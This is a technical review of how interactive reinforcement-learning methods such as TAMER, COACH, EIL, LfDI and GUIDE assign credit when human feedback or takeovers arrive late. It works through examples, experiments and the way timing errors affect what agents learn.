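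One way round this is to slow the task down until each reward seems to have only one action it could refer to. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, had people train an agent to play Tetris and treated each placement of a piece as a single action. Any feedback given while the agent was placing one piece counted towards the piece before it. This gives trainers plenty of time, but it assumes that they never comment early. Someone who praises a piece while it is still falling towards a good spot rewards the previous placement.

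Early comments of this kind are quite likely. The same paper cites a study by Thomaz and Cakmak in which people teaching a robot to handle objects often took the object away before the robot finished its action. The teachers may have seen that finishing the action would not help.

Xu and colleagues tried to replace the button with brain signals. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical signal that electrodes on the scalp can pick up. Five people watched an agent make a move every 1.5 seconds, and software matched the recordings to the moves. This removes the delay of pressing a button and makes it much clearer which move a signal belongs to. But the software sometimes misreads the signals, and the moves were far enough apart that a button might have worked too.

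A simpler method is to ask people which behaviour their feedback is about. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed 62 people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. The robot did well in two videos and made a mistake in the other four, such as missing a cup of tomatoes or adding dishwasher pods to the bowl. Participants gave feedback and marked the start and end of the segment it applied to.

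People marked shorter parts when the robot made a mistake than when it succeeded. The difference was clear among the 32 people who had to choose between rating the robot and correcting its movements, and weaker among the 30 who wrote comments in their own words. The first group also marked shorter parts for mistakes they considered more serious.

Any algorithm that treats praise and criticism alike has a problem, because the two may apply to different lengths of time. A trainer may say "bad" about the moment when the gripper failed to close, but "good" about the whole trip from the table to the bowl. If the algorithm applies both to the same period of about half a second, it may penalise harmless actions around the mistake and fail to reward much of what the trainer wanted to praise.

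Huang and colleagues' participants, however, watched recordings and could move back and forth through a video before they answered. They could say what their feedback was for, but the study could not measure how late they would have pressed a button during live training. A researcher could measure both the intended action and the delay by recording presses during live training, then replaying the session and asking the trainer to mark the action each press was for. Trainers would misremember some presses, but the researcher would not have to guess the target of every one.

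## How TAMER and COACH assign credit for delayed feedback

A learning algorithm has to make an assumption about the trainer's timing to decide which action a press was for. TAMER (2009) divides the credit for each press among the actions within a range of plausible delays. COACH (2017) looks back by one fixed delay and gives gradually less credit to older actions. Later algorithms built on both. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to three-dimensional games.

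### Learning to predict the trainer

A TAMER agent learns to predict how much human reward each action would earn in the current situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not try to collect as much reward as possible over the whole task, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered each action's later effects when giving reward.

In the simplest version, the agent adds up the trainer's presses since its last action, then moves its predicted reward part of the way towards that total. Suppose it predicted 0.2 for a left turn and the trainer presses "good", which counts as 1. The error is 0.8, and if the agent corrects a tenth of it, the new prediction is 0.28.

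If the trainer presses nothing, the 2009 version leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training. This is sensible, but it means that an agent that wrongly expects praise for driving straight will keep expecting it until the trainer presses "bad" or gives less praise than the agent predicted.

The agent also never tries an action at random. Knox and Stone found that this did not matter in their tasks, because a trainer can punish an unwanted action until the agent predicts less reward for it than for another action.

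### Dividing one press among several actions

If an agent acts only every few seconds, the whole press can go to its latest action. For faster agents, TAMER uses a delay distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible lag between an action and the feedback meant for it. Each recent action occupies a slot of time, and its share of the credit is the probability that the lag falls within that slot. For an action that began *b* seconds before the press and ended *a* seconds before it, the share is

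c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

where f is the probability density of the delay. The share is therefore the area under the delay curve between *a* and *b*. The shares of all recent actions add up to 1, because the method assumes that each press is meant for exactly one action. Knox and Stone knew that this would sometimes be wrong, but expected little harm because the credit is spread over several actions anyway.

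Knox and Stone used this method in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds. They treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely and all others as impossible, so f is 1/0.4 = 2.5 within that range and zero outside it. If the trainer presses the button just as an action ends, the actions share the credit as follows.

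| Action | Time before the press | Overlap with the assumed range | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Four earlier | 0.60 to 0.75 s | none | 0 |

If a trainer takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the intended action gets no credit, and three later actions get all of it. When a trainer praises an action that is about to begin, all the credit goes to actions that have already ended.

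A wider range covers more of the slow presses but gives each action less credit. With the range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that Knox and colleagues used for the robot Nexi, the action that the trainer meant to reward with the 0.7-second press would get 0.25 of the credit. In a later experiment with a slower agent, Knox and Stone used 0.15 to 0.4 seconds.

The version of TAMER on Nexi also kept a separate total for each action, so several quick presses added up to a stronger reward. In the Mountain Car example, a "good" press would add 0.25 to the total of one action and 0.375 to each of two others. Once an action was too old to receive more credit, the agent used its total as a training example.

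### The first TAMER experiments

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained them in Mountain Car. The trainers gave positive and negative rewards with two keys and knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. At least a quarter of them for each task could not program.

In Tetris, human feedback gave the agents a very fast start but a much lower final score than the best other methods reached. The agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by their third game, while Knox and Stone could get Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to clear only about 30 after hundreds of games. Other researchers' methods eventually did far better. The best cleared more than 500,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500.

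The Tetris agents placed less than one piece a second and did not use the delay correction, so these results provide no evidence about it.

The Mountain Car agents did use the correction. Each trainer taught three agents, with 20 attempts per agent, and Knox and Stone analysed the second and third agents. On average, these agents reached the goal faster than a version of Sarsa tuned to learn quickly. In the first five attempts, they also beat a version tuned for longer training, and after that the two did about equally well. The agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than this second version. The four trainers without a computer-science background did at least as well as the other 15.

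People can therefore train a fast agent with TAMER even though they cannot label its individual actions. But Knox and Stone did not train any Mountain Car agents without the delay correction, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the correction helped. Timing errors may also matter less in Mountain Car, because the car often has to accelerate in the same direction for several steps, so credit given to a neighbouring step would still go to the right action.

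### Feedback that depends on earlier behaviour

TAMER treats feedback as a judgment of the action alone. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), it assumes that the trainer's feedback does not depend on the agent's current policy. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so they recommended learning methods that could adapt, but had not tested the idea.

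MacGlashan and colleagues tested it online with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, so the feedback had no effect on it. Each participant saw two bad, two alright or two good walks, followed by an alright one. The first step of that last walk was identical for everyone, and the researchers compared the feedback on it. The average was 9.8 among participants whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. Only the group whose dog had been bad differed reliably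 from the others.

This is good evidence that the same action can earn praise or criticism depending on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues go further and propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its usual policy. V is the expected total if it follows its usual policy from the start. The advantage, Q − V, is positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour, and it shrinks to zero as the agent adopts the action. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would gradually stop praising a behaviour as the agent learned it, which animal trainers often recommend.

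The dog experiment only partly supports this. A dog that takes the same route on all three walks is behaving as usual, so the advantage of its first step should be about zero. Yet the participants who watched this dog gave the lowest average rating of the three groups. They probably also compared its route with the shortest one, which they knew it should take. Feedback seems to depend on both the agent's past behaviour and the trainer's goal.

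### How COACH changes a policy

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, does not predict the trainer's feedback. Its policy gives each action a probability, the agent picks at random according to these probabilities, and the feedback changes them directly. The basic update is

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, α is the size of each correction, f is the feedback, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger correction each time, which makes up for their receiving feedback less often.

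For agents that act quickly, MacGlashan and colleagues added a fixed lag and an eligibility trace. When feedback arrives, the latest *d* actions get no credit, and the action *d* steps back gets full credit. Each older action gets a fixed fraction λ of the credit given to the action after it, so an action *k* steps old has a weight of λ^(k−d) for *k* ≥ *d*.

The test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The lag was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, and λ was 0.95. An action 18 steps old, from about 0.6 seconds before the press, gets 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54 times as much credit as the action six steps old. At 24 steps, or 0.8 seconds, the ratio is still 0.40.

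Unlike TAMER's delay range in Mountain Car, this trace has no upper limit, so a trainer who responds after 0.7 seconds still gives the intended action some credit. But the trace also gives about 38% of the credit to actions more than 0.8 seconds old, longer than the delay MacGlashan and colleagues expected. The action 0.2 seconds back always gets the most credit, although that is the shortest delay they expected and probably not the most common.

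The trainer could also give a stronger reward, worth 4 instead of 1, which used a second trace with λ = 0.9999. This trace fades so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still has about 70% of its original weight. The trainer can therefore reward a long sequence of actions with one press, but that press also rewards any mistakes the robot made along the way.

### When misplaced credit cancels out

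TAMER and COACH also give credit to actions that the trainer did not mean to reward but that happened at about the same time as the intended one. This unintended credit sometimes cancels out over many pieces of feedback.

In the earlier example of rewards that arrived at random, 14 followed action A, which the learner chose 70% of the time, and two followed action B, which it chose 10% of the time. COACH divides each push by the action's probability, so A gets 14/0.7 = 20 and B gets 2/0.1 = 20. The other actions also get 20 each. COACH therefore pushes every probability up equally, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise and the pushes cancel.

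The same result holds for any number of actions. Suppose a bystander action receives an average feedback of *c*, whichever action it happens to be. The average update is then the sum over all actions of their probability times their push:

Σ π(s, a) × c × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) = c × ∇ Σ π(s, a) = c × ∇1 = 0

MacGlashan and colleagues use the same property to show that any part of the feedback that does not depend on the action has no average effect on learning. Credit for the intended action does not average out to zero, because the trainer's praise depends on whether the agent took that action. COACH can therefore learn the right action even when most of the credit from each press goes to other actions, as long as the right action gets some credit and the other actions vary.

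This cancellation holds only on average, and a short training session may end before it happens. Suppose an agent drives straight after 99% of its left turns and the trainer praises 30 of those turns. There is about a 74% chance that the agent drives straight after all 30. In that case, each late press makes driving straight slightly more likely, and no exception occurs to reverse the change.

If the agent drives straight after every turn, the praise could equally well be for the turn, the straight driving or the combination, and no algorithm can tell which from these presses alone. If an action's probability is already 1, the basic COACH update cannot make it more likely, nor can it show that another action would have been better. As with the dog that sat and then stood up, only varied experience can show which action the trainer was praising.

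The calculation also requires the policy itself to choose the bystander action. Suppose a safety program makes a robot drive straight after every left turn, and the software records this as the robot's own choice. Driving straight then reliably comes with praise while the alternatives do not, so COACH strengthens driving straight along with the turn.

TAMER does not divide by an action's probability, but its errors can still even out. If the different bystander actions occur about equally often, their predicted rewards rise by about the same amount, and the intended action's rises more. The actions are then ranked correctly, which is enough because the agent takes the one with the highest predicted reward. But this rule also limits the variation, since the agent tends to repeat the same sequence of actions in the same situation. In Mountain Car, some variation came from starting each attempt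 at a random position near the bottom of the valley.

TAMER's delay correction reduces, but does not solve, the problem of the agent that always drives straight after turning. In that example, the agent takes six more actions in the 0.6 seconds before the press. With a delay range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, driving straight gets four sixths of the credit, and the turn and the action before it get one sixth each. Driving straight therefore gets four times as much credit as the turn, compared with nearly nine times with the simple eligibility trace.

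Nexi's software had an extra protection, which Knox and colleagues intended to limit erratic behaviour after mistaken feedback. It predicted the reward for an action by averaging the rewards from the most similar situations in which the robot had taken that action before. The number of situations it averaged grew with the square root of the number of examples, so with 100 examples it averaged ten. Averaging helps if the mistakes are scattered, but it doesn't remove an error that all ten examples share.

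### Credit that reaches too far back

An eligibility trace can also assign feedback for a later action to earlier ones. If a robot turns correctly and then drives into a wall, the trace applies the trainer's negative feedback to both actions.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of error cancels if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so its average over the agent's choices is zero. The praise and criticism that an earlier action receives from later ones therefore balance out on average. The proof holds even if the trace does not fade within an attempt.

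It assumes that the feedback is consistent and arrives with the action it refers to, so it does not show that COACH can handle slow trainers. Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy when feedback follows other rules, such as 1 for every correct action and 0 for every incorrect one. This happens because COACH ignores the task's discounting of later rewards, a separate problem from the timing of the presses.

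MacGlashan and colleagues changed COACH's basic formula for the TurtleBot, which weakens the averaging argument. Their version changes the robot's preference for an action directly, because this taught the robot new responses faster. A stray reward then raises the preference for whichever action gets the credit, without correcting for how common that action is. Common actions therefore gain more from stray praise, and the effect cancels only if praise and criticism balance, which they rarely do in practice. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts.

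### COACH against TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared the algorithms in a simulated grid, with a program instead of a person giving the feedback. TAMER learned slightly better than COACH when the program gave positive feedback for correct actions regardless of the agent's policy, which is the kind of feedback TAMER was designed for. COACH was designed for feedback that equals the advantage, and it did best when the program gave that kind. With that feedback, 29% of the TAMER agents failed to reach the goal within the time limit in any of their 100 attempts.

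These experiments did not test reaction time, because the program gave its feedback immediately and both algorithms applied it to the latest action. In another condition, the agent received feedback only for reaching the goal or entering squares it should avoid. COACH learned poorly without an eligibility trace but reasonably well with one. The trace helped because early moves affected whether the agent reached the goal many steps later. This delay between a move and its result is different from a trainer's delay in pressing a button.

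One of the researchers then used a games controller to train the TurtleBot with both algorithms. Both allowed for human delay, TAMER with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and COACH with its lag and traces. The robot had to learn five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. It learned all five with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones, such as following the ball, but not the two that combined separately trained parts.

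In one of the failures, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach and turn away from the ball, then to do the same with the cylinder. By the time the TAMER robot had learned the second part, it had forgotten some of the first and drifted off course on its way to the ball. In the other failure, the trainer used the ball as a lure to lead the robot to the cylinder and then gave it one large reward. COACH's slow trace could apply this reward to the whole journey, while TAMER applied it only to the last 0.8 seconds.

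The researchers then ran a simpler test to find out why TAMER forgot. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it began to move forward.

The reward made the robot stop doing what the trainer had just praised. Suppose the robot predicted a reward of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer then pressed once to reward it for staying still. A single press is worth 1, so the prediction for staying still was 3 too high. If the robot corrects half of this error, that prediction falls to 2.5, which is less than the 3 for moving forward.

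Timing did not cause this failure. The robot was already standing still when the trainer pressed the button, so pressing earlier or later during that pause would have credited the same action. TAMER credited the right behaviour, but modest praise counted against that behaviour because it was lower than the reward TAMER had learned to predict. COACH avoids the problem because any positive feedback makes the credited action more likely.

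The robot study is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm handles delay better. Its only trainer was a co-author who deliberately reduced praise for behaviour the robot had learned, which suits COACH and harms TAMER. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, calls COACH a potentially better alternative to TAMER but says it is unclear how COACH compares with other versions of TAMER.

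### Praise as a long-run score

Correctly timed praise can also teach an agent to go round in circles if the algorithm treats human reward as a score to collect over time. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms do this, weighting later rewards by a discount factor, γ. TAMER in effect uses γ = 0, so only the reward for the current action matters.

Suppose a trainer praises a robot for most of its steps towards a goal, and the robot finds a loop that earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever gives a discounted return of about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and stops the rewards, so the robot gets a higher return by never reaching it. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits.

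They tested this by training new agents with different discount factors on the rewards that the 19 Mountain Car trainers had given. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The recorded rewards and their timing errors were the same each time, so timing cannot explain why the agents did so much worse at high discount factors.

Knox and Stone also had 42 people train agents live to guide a simulated robot to water, using various discount factors, because people might give different rewards if they saw the agents going in circles. Performance again fell as the discount factor rose, even though these trainers could adapt. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's rewards created at least one loop that an agent with a discount factor of 1 would have chosen over the goal.

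Programmers can write bonuses that don't reward an agent for going in loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard method, in which each bonus is the discounted change in a fixed measure of progress. These bonuses don't change which policy is best, because the agent loses by going back whatever it gained by moving forward. This guarantee doesn't apply when a trainer praises good steps and ignores bad ones.

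Knox and Stone's simpler solution was to have the software send the robot back to the start when it reached the water and keep counting rewards, so that finishing no longer ended the rewards. Agents then did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Some agents with γ = 0.99 also learned more than the route. When the researchers blocked the usual path, nine of the 19 successfully trained agents with this discount factor found another way to the water, while none of those with γ = 0 or 0.7 did.

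## Training experiments that vary or correct for late human feedback

None of the comparisons between TAMER and COACH varied how late the trainer was, so they can't show how much delay matters. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested this with supervisors who take over a robot's controls instead of rewarding it. A simulated humanoid scored 4,165 points after training with prompt takeovers, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with late takeovers. Its runs also ended early about three times as often with late takeovers as with prompt ones.

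The humanoid robot had the same amount of supervisor data in each condition, so a shortage of examples does not explain the lower scores, but the examples began at different points. The training method, HG-DAgger, copies what the supervisor does during a takeover and learns nothing from the robot's own actions before it. Late takeovers therefore show the robot how to recover from a near-fall but rarely how to keep its balance.

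The supervisor was a program, because the humanoid is too hard for people to control. At every step it compared the robot's action with an expert policy's, and it took over when the total error over a recent window exceeded a set limit. The experiment delayed takeovers by raising this limit, so it varied the supervisor's tolerance rather than its reaction time. Even the most tolerant version could respond at once to a single huge error, unlike a distracted person.

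This test measured only performance. Zhu and colleagues mention that with more takeovers, all the methods they tried easily come close to expert performance on the humanoid. If that is also true when the takeovers are late, the delay slowed the humanoid's learning but did not cause a lasting bad habit.

A very prompt supervisor is not always best, however. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) varied how much error a programmed supervisor tolerated before stepping in during a driving simulation, and compared the results after 200 steps. When the supervisor stepped in at the slightest error, the car learned less well because it rarely got into situations it could learn from. It also learned badly when the supervisor hardly ever stepped in. A patient supervisor gave fewer demonstrations, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept the amount equal.

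### When no takeover counts as approval

Spencer and colleagues wanted to use the steps that HG-DAgger throws away. Their method, EIL, assumes that a supervisor who does not take over is satisfied with what the robot is doing. It labels the steps shortly before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good, in effect turning the timing of the takeover into rewards and punishments. The robot then learns to stay in good situations as well as to copy the supervisor's corrections.

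This works if the supervisor takes over as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose the bad window covers 15 steps, but the robot began to drift off the road 40 steps before the takeover. EIL labels the first 25 steps of the drift as good, so the robot learns that starting to drift is acceptable.

Spencer and colleagues used a 15-step window because their robot car planned that far ahead, and they expected this to be much longer than a person's reaction time. They wrote that a badly chosen window would gradually reduce EIL's performance to about the level of HG-DAgger.

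Zhu and colleagues found a much worse result when human experts supervised a simulated car on a busy four-lane highway. Every run of the car trained with EIL ended early because the car left the road or hit another vehicle, compared with 85% of runs with HG-DAgger. They had tried several ways of labelling the steps and chose to treat a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover.

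Zhu and colleagues argue that late takeovers put real mistakes outside the window, so EIL labels them as good and becomes too optimistic about dangerous driving. The car trained with EIL drove faster than those trained with HG-DAgger or their own new method, which fits this explanation. Its fast, reckless driving could well be a spurious behaviour, but they did not check which mistakes EIL had labelled as good, or train EIL on prompt takeovers for comparison.

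Results on other tasks were mixed. On the humanoid task, EIL scored 2,433, well below HG-DAgger's 3,344 with the same late takeovers. But in two other driving tasks, a roundabout and a left turn across traffic, EIL's runs ended early slightly less often than HG-DAgger's, so late takeovers do not always make EIL fail.

Spencer and colleagues found a clearer example of an unwanted habit when they trained a real robot car, a tenth of normal size, to turn a corner without hitting anything. With HG-DAgger the car learned to avoid collisions, but it wove about, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than with EIL. The supervisor took over only when the car was in trouble, so HG-DAgger's examples were mostly sharp corrections. The car apparently learned to make such corrections even when it didn't need them. This explanation is plausible, but Spencer and colleagues did not vary the timing of the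 takeovers to see whether earlier, gentler corrections would have prevented the habit.

They also tested an inconsistent supervisor, a program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking moments in a racing game. EIL therefore labelled some bad situations as good and some good ones as bad. It learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. HG-DAgger doesn't use these labels but also stopped improving, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

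### Asking supervisors how late they were

Zhu and colleagues propose Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), in which the supervisor grades each takeover from 1 to 4. A 1 means the car had made only a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly. A 2 means a serious mistake, such as one that would have caused a crash within ten steps. A 3 means the run would have ended without immediate action, and a 4 means the supervisor was too late to save it. The grades describe how far the mistake had gone, which is easier to judge than a delay in seconds. Supervisors can assign them after all the driving is over.

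LfDI does not decide in advance which steps before a takeover were bad. It learns a cost for each action in each situation by comparing whole stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, as long as the supervisor was no more tolerant during the second stretch. If the model gives the two stretches total costs of C₁ and C₂, it estimates the probability that the first is worse as

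P = exp(C₁) / (exp(C₁) + exp(C₂))

With costs of 3 and 1, P is about 0.88. Training adjusts the costs so that the model gives a high probability to the stretch that led to a takeover.

Suppose one of these stretches contains steady driving and then a swerve. Many stretches without a takeover also contain steady driving, so the model fits the data best by giving the swerve a high penalty. The car then learns to avoid heavily penalized actions as well as to copy the supervisor.

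The table gives the highway results, including three weakened versions of LfDI. Distance and speed are in the simulator's own units.

| Training method | Runs that ended early | Average distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 100% | 130 | 2.77 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 | 2.34 |
| LfDI | 34% | 928 | 2.23 |
| LfDI with inaccurate grades | 58% | 706 | 2.20 |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised runs | 50% | 833 | 2.29 |
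| LfDI without noise training | 99% | 381 | 3.01 |

The gap between 34% and 85% overstates the benefit of asking about lateness, because LfDI also learned from extra unsupervised runs, which HG-DAgger cannot use. Without that extra data, 50% of LfDI's runs ended early, still far below HG-DAgger's 85%.

The grades seem to matter. For the version with inaccurate grades, Zhu and colleagues replaced each supervisor's answer with the level of tolerance they had asked the supervisor to aim for. Early endings rose from 34% to 58%. They did not test a version without grades.

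The last row weakens the paper's explanation for EIL's failure. In noise training, LfDI adds random errors to the supervisor's actions and learns to give larger errors a higher cost. Without noise training, the car drove even faster than the EIL car and nearly every run ended early, although the model still had the supervisors' grades. A poorly trained cost model can therefore produce reckless driving even when it has information about the delay.

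LfDI's advantage was smaller in the other driving tasks. At the roundabout, 24% of its runs ended early, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger. On the left turn, the figures were 40% and 45%. The highway task also provided over 2,200 takeovers, the most of any task, so LfDI had more to learn from. All these comparisons concern performance, and Zhu and colleagues did not identify a particular bad habit that LfDI had prevented.

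### What makes people take over

A supervisor who takes over from a robot may be reacting to a period of poor progress rather than a single mistake. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks, and used a separately trained expert policy to judge the robots' actions. Actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good, relative to the best available action, as actions at other times. But takeovers tended to follow a period in which the robot had stopped making progress or had lost progress it had already made.

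When a person takes over from an agent in response to a whole stretch of behaviour, subtracting a fixed reaction time will not find the mistake behind the takeover. The agent's recent progress is also only a rough guide to when people will step in. In new data, a model based on that progress predicted 61% of interventions, but only about one in six of its predictions was right.

Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by how well they worked with four real people, then repeated the ranking with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the people. The one that reacted to single bad actions and the one that stepped in at random produced different rankings. The test was small, but it suggests that the timing programmed into a simulated supervisor can determine which algorithm looks best. The program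 that supervised the humanoid added up errors over time, so it was probably more realistic than one that reacts to single actions.

Q-OIL, the method the paper introduces, gives the robot a bonus for each step in which a person is correcting it. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person did, but it can also reward the mistake that led to the takeover, because reinforcement learning usually values an action partly by the rewards that follow it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 adds about 0.45 to the value of an action ten steps earlier.

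Teegavarapu and colleagues show the result in a simple 20-by-20 grid. The bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. The first, Q_task, learns only from the task's own reward. The second, which guides the robot's choices, is trained towards

reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(next situation, next action)

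The value of everything that happens later comes from Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so a bonus cannot spread to earlier actions.

Unlike most of these experiments, the grid test links a specific wrong behaviour to misplaced credit. However, the misplaced credit came from how the algorithm spread the bonus, and it would have occurred even with perfectly timed takeovers. For the simulated robot tasks, Teegavarapu and colleagues report only that larger bonuses lowered success rates when the separate estimates were removed.

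### Rewards up to two steps late

Feedback can also be late when a trainer gives rewards instead of taking over. In 2018, *DQN-TAMER* tested the effect of this delay in a small simulated maze. A program acted as the trainer, giving +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. When the researchers added a delay, the feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% and two steps late 10%. A learner that treated all the feedback as immediate would credit 70% of it to the wrong action.

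One agent added the trainer's feedback to the maze's own reward. It did better than an agent that ignored the trainer when the feedback was immediate, but only about as well when the feedback was delayed. Early in the paper, the researchers describe the effect of late feedback as totally "negative", but these results show that the delay removed the benefit of the feedback, not that it made the agent worse than one without a trainer. The maze's own reward, which was never late, may have limited the damage.

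The paper's own method learns from the trainer and the maze separately, and treats delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. It outperformed the other methods even though this assumption was wrong. It also reduces the weight of the trainer's feedback by 0.01% at every step, which leaves about 37% after 10,000 steps. Any bad habit learned from misplaced feedback should therefore fade too, provided the task has a reliable reward of its own.

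The delays averaged only 0.8 steps, so the maze experiment provides little evidence about fast agents such as the TurtleBot, which makes many more decisions before a person can respond. The researchers compared the agents' scores but did not examine what behaviours the agents had learned from the delayed feedback.

### Live users in a card game

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had people train an agent while playing a game with it. The person and the agent collected matching sets of cards in a three-dimensional world. The person typed instructions and could press a "good" or "bad" button at any time while the agent followed the instructions.

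To allow for reaction time, the software subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press and assigned the press to the action under way at that earlier time. If one action began at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.8, the first received any presses between 10.2 and 11.0 seconds. If an action received several presses, the software counted it as good or bad according to which kind was more common.

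By this rule, only 63.1% of actions received feedback. People often wait a few steps to see where an agent is going before they judge its turn, so Suhr and Artzi gave each action without feedback the reward of the next action that had feedback, if there was one within the next eight actions. They made an exception when a user criticised the agent for stopping, presumably because an agent can walk the right way and then stop too soon.

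Passing rewards back raised the share of actions with feedback to 82.2%. In a manual check of 100 instructions, about 7% of the rewards were wrong, and passing rewards back did not increase this rate. Suhr and Artzi also removed some feedback that conflicted with the game, such as praise for selecting cards that did not match, which probably helped limit errors.

Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions the agent followed correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Part of this improvement came from users learning how to instruct it. When people played with the first and last versions without knowing which was which, the first scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so most of the gain was due to the agent.

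The timing corrections may have contributed little to this. In a separate comparison, an agent trained with passed-back rewards led in the third round, 80.3% to 78.1%, but the agent without them soon caught up. Suhr and Artzi did not test an agent without the 0.2-second correction, or with a longer one. Normal human delays are often longer than 0.2 seconds, so many presses may still have been assigned to an action after the intended one. Passing rewards back would have corrected some of these errors, because the intended action would also receive the reward if it had none of its own.

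In this study, people also checked the agent's behaviour for seven kinds of error, such as missing a card or picking up an extra one. Over the 11 rounds, six became rarer, and the seventh, taking inefficient routes, stayed about as common. If mistimed feedback had been teaching the agent one of these errors, that error should have become more common. The agent may still have picked up bad habits that were not on the list, but this is reasonable evidence that ordinary users can train an agent live without teaching it obvious ones.

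### Continuous ratings

A trainer who rates an agent continuously does not have to decide when to press a button. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate an agent by hovering a mouse over a scale while the agent bowled, searched a maze for treasure or chased an opponent through a maze. At each step, the agent's reward was the current rating plus any reward from the game.

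The software shifted every rating back by two seconds in the bowling game and one second in the mazes. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after trying the tasks themselves. They argue that it is reasonable to assume a constant delay for continuous ratings, though they say the delay varies between people and tasks.

With continuous ratings, a wrong guess about the delay causes errors only around changes in the agent's behaviour. If an agent that has been searching well runs into a wall, and the trainer lowers the rating 1.5 seconds later, moving the ratings one second earlier leaves a good rating on the first half second at the wall, but the rest are correct. About 5% of the ratings will be wrong if the agent switches between good and bad behaviour every ten seconds, and half will be wrong if it switches every second.

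In the maze games, agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the game's reward alone. They also did much better than agents trained with a modern version of TAMER, which divided each piece of feedback among the actions taken 0.2 to 1 second before it. If people took about a second to respond, as GUIDE assumed, most of this credit went to actions after the intended one. However, the two methods used different kinds of feedback, and only GUIDE used the game's reward, so the comparison does not show how much the timing mattered.

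Before training their agents, participants took a reflex test in which they clicked when a screen turned green. People with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in the chase game, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because their ratings matched the agent's actions more closely. This is weak evidence that delay mattered, because people who react quickly may also pay closer attention.

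After ten minutes of human training, GUIDE trained the agent for another ten minutes with a model that had learned to imitate the person's ratings. Such a model also learns any consistent timing errors in the ratings, so the agent keeps learning from those errors after the person has stopped.

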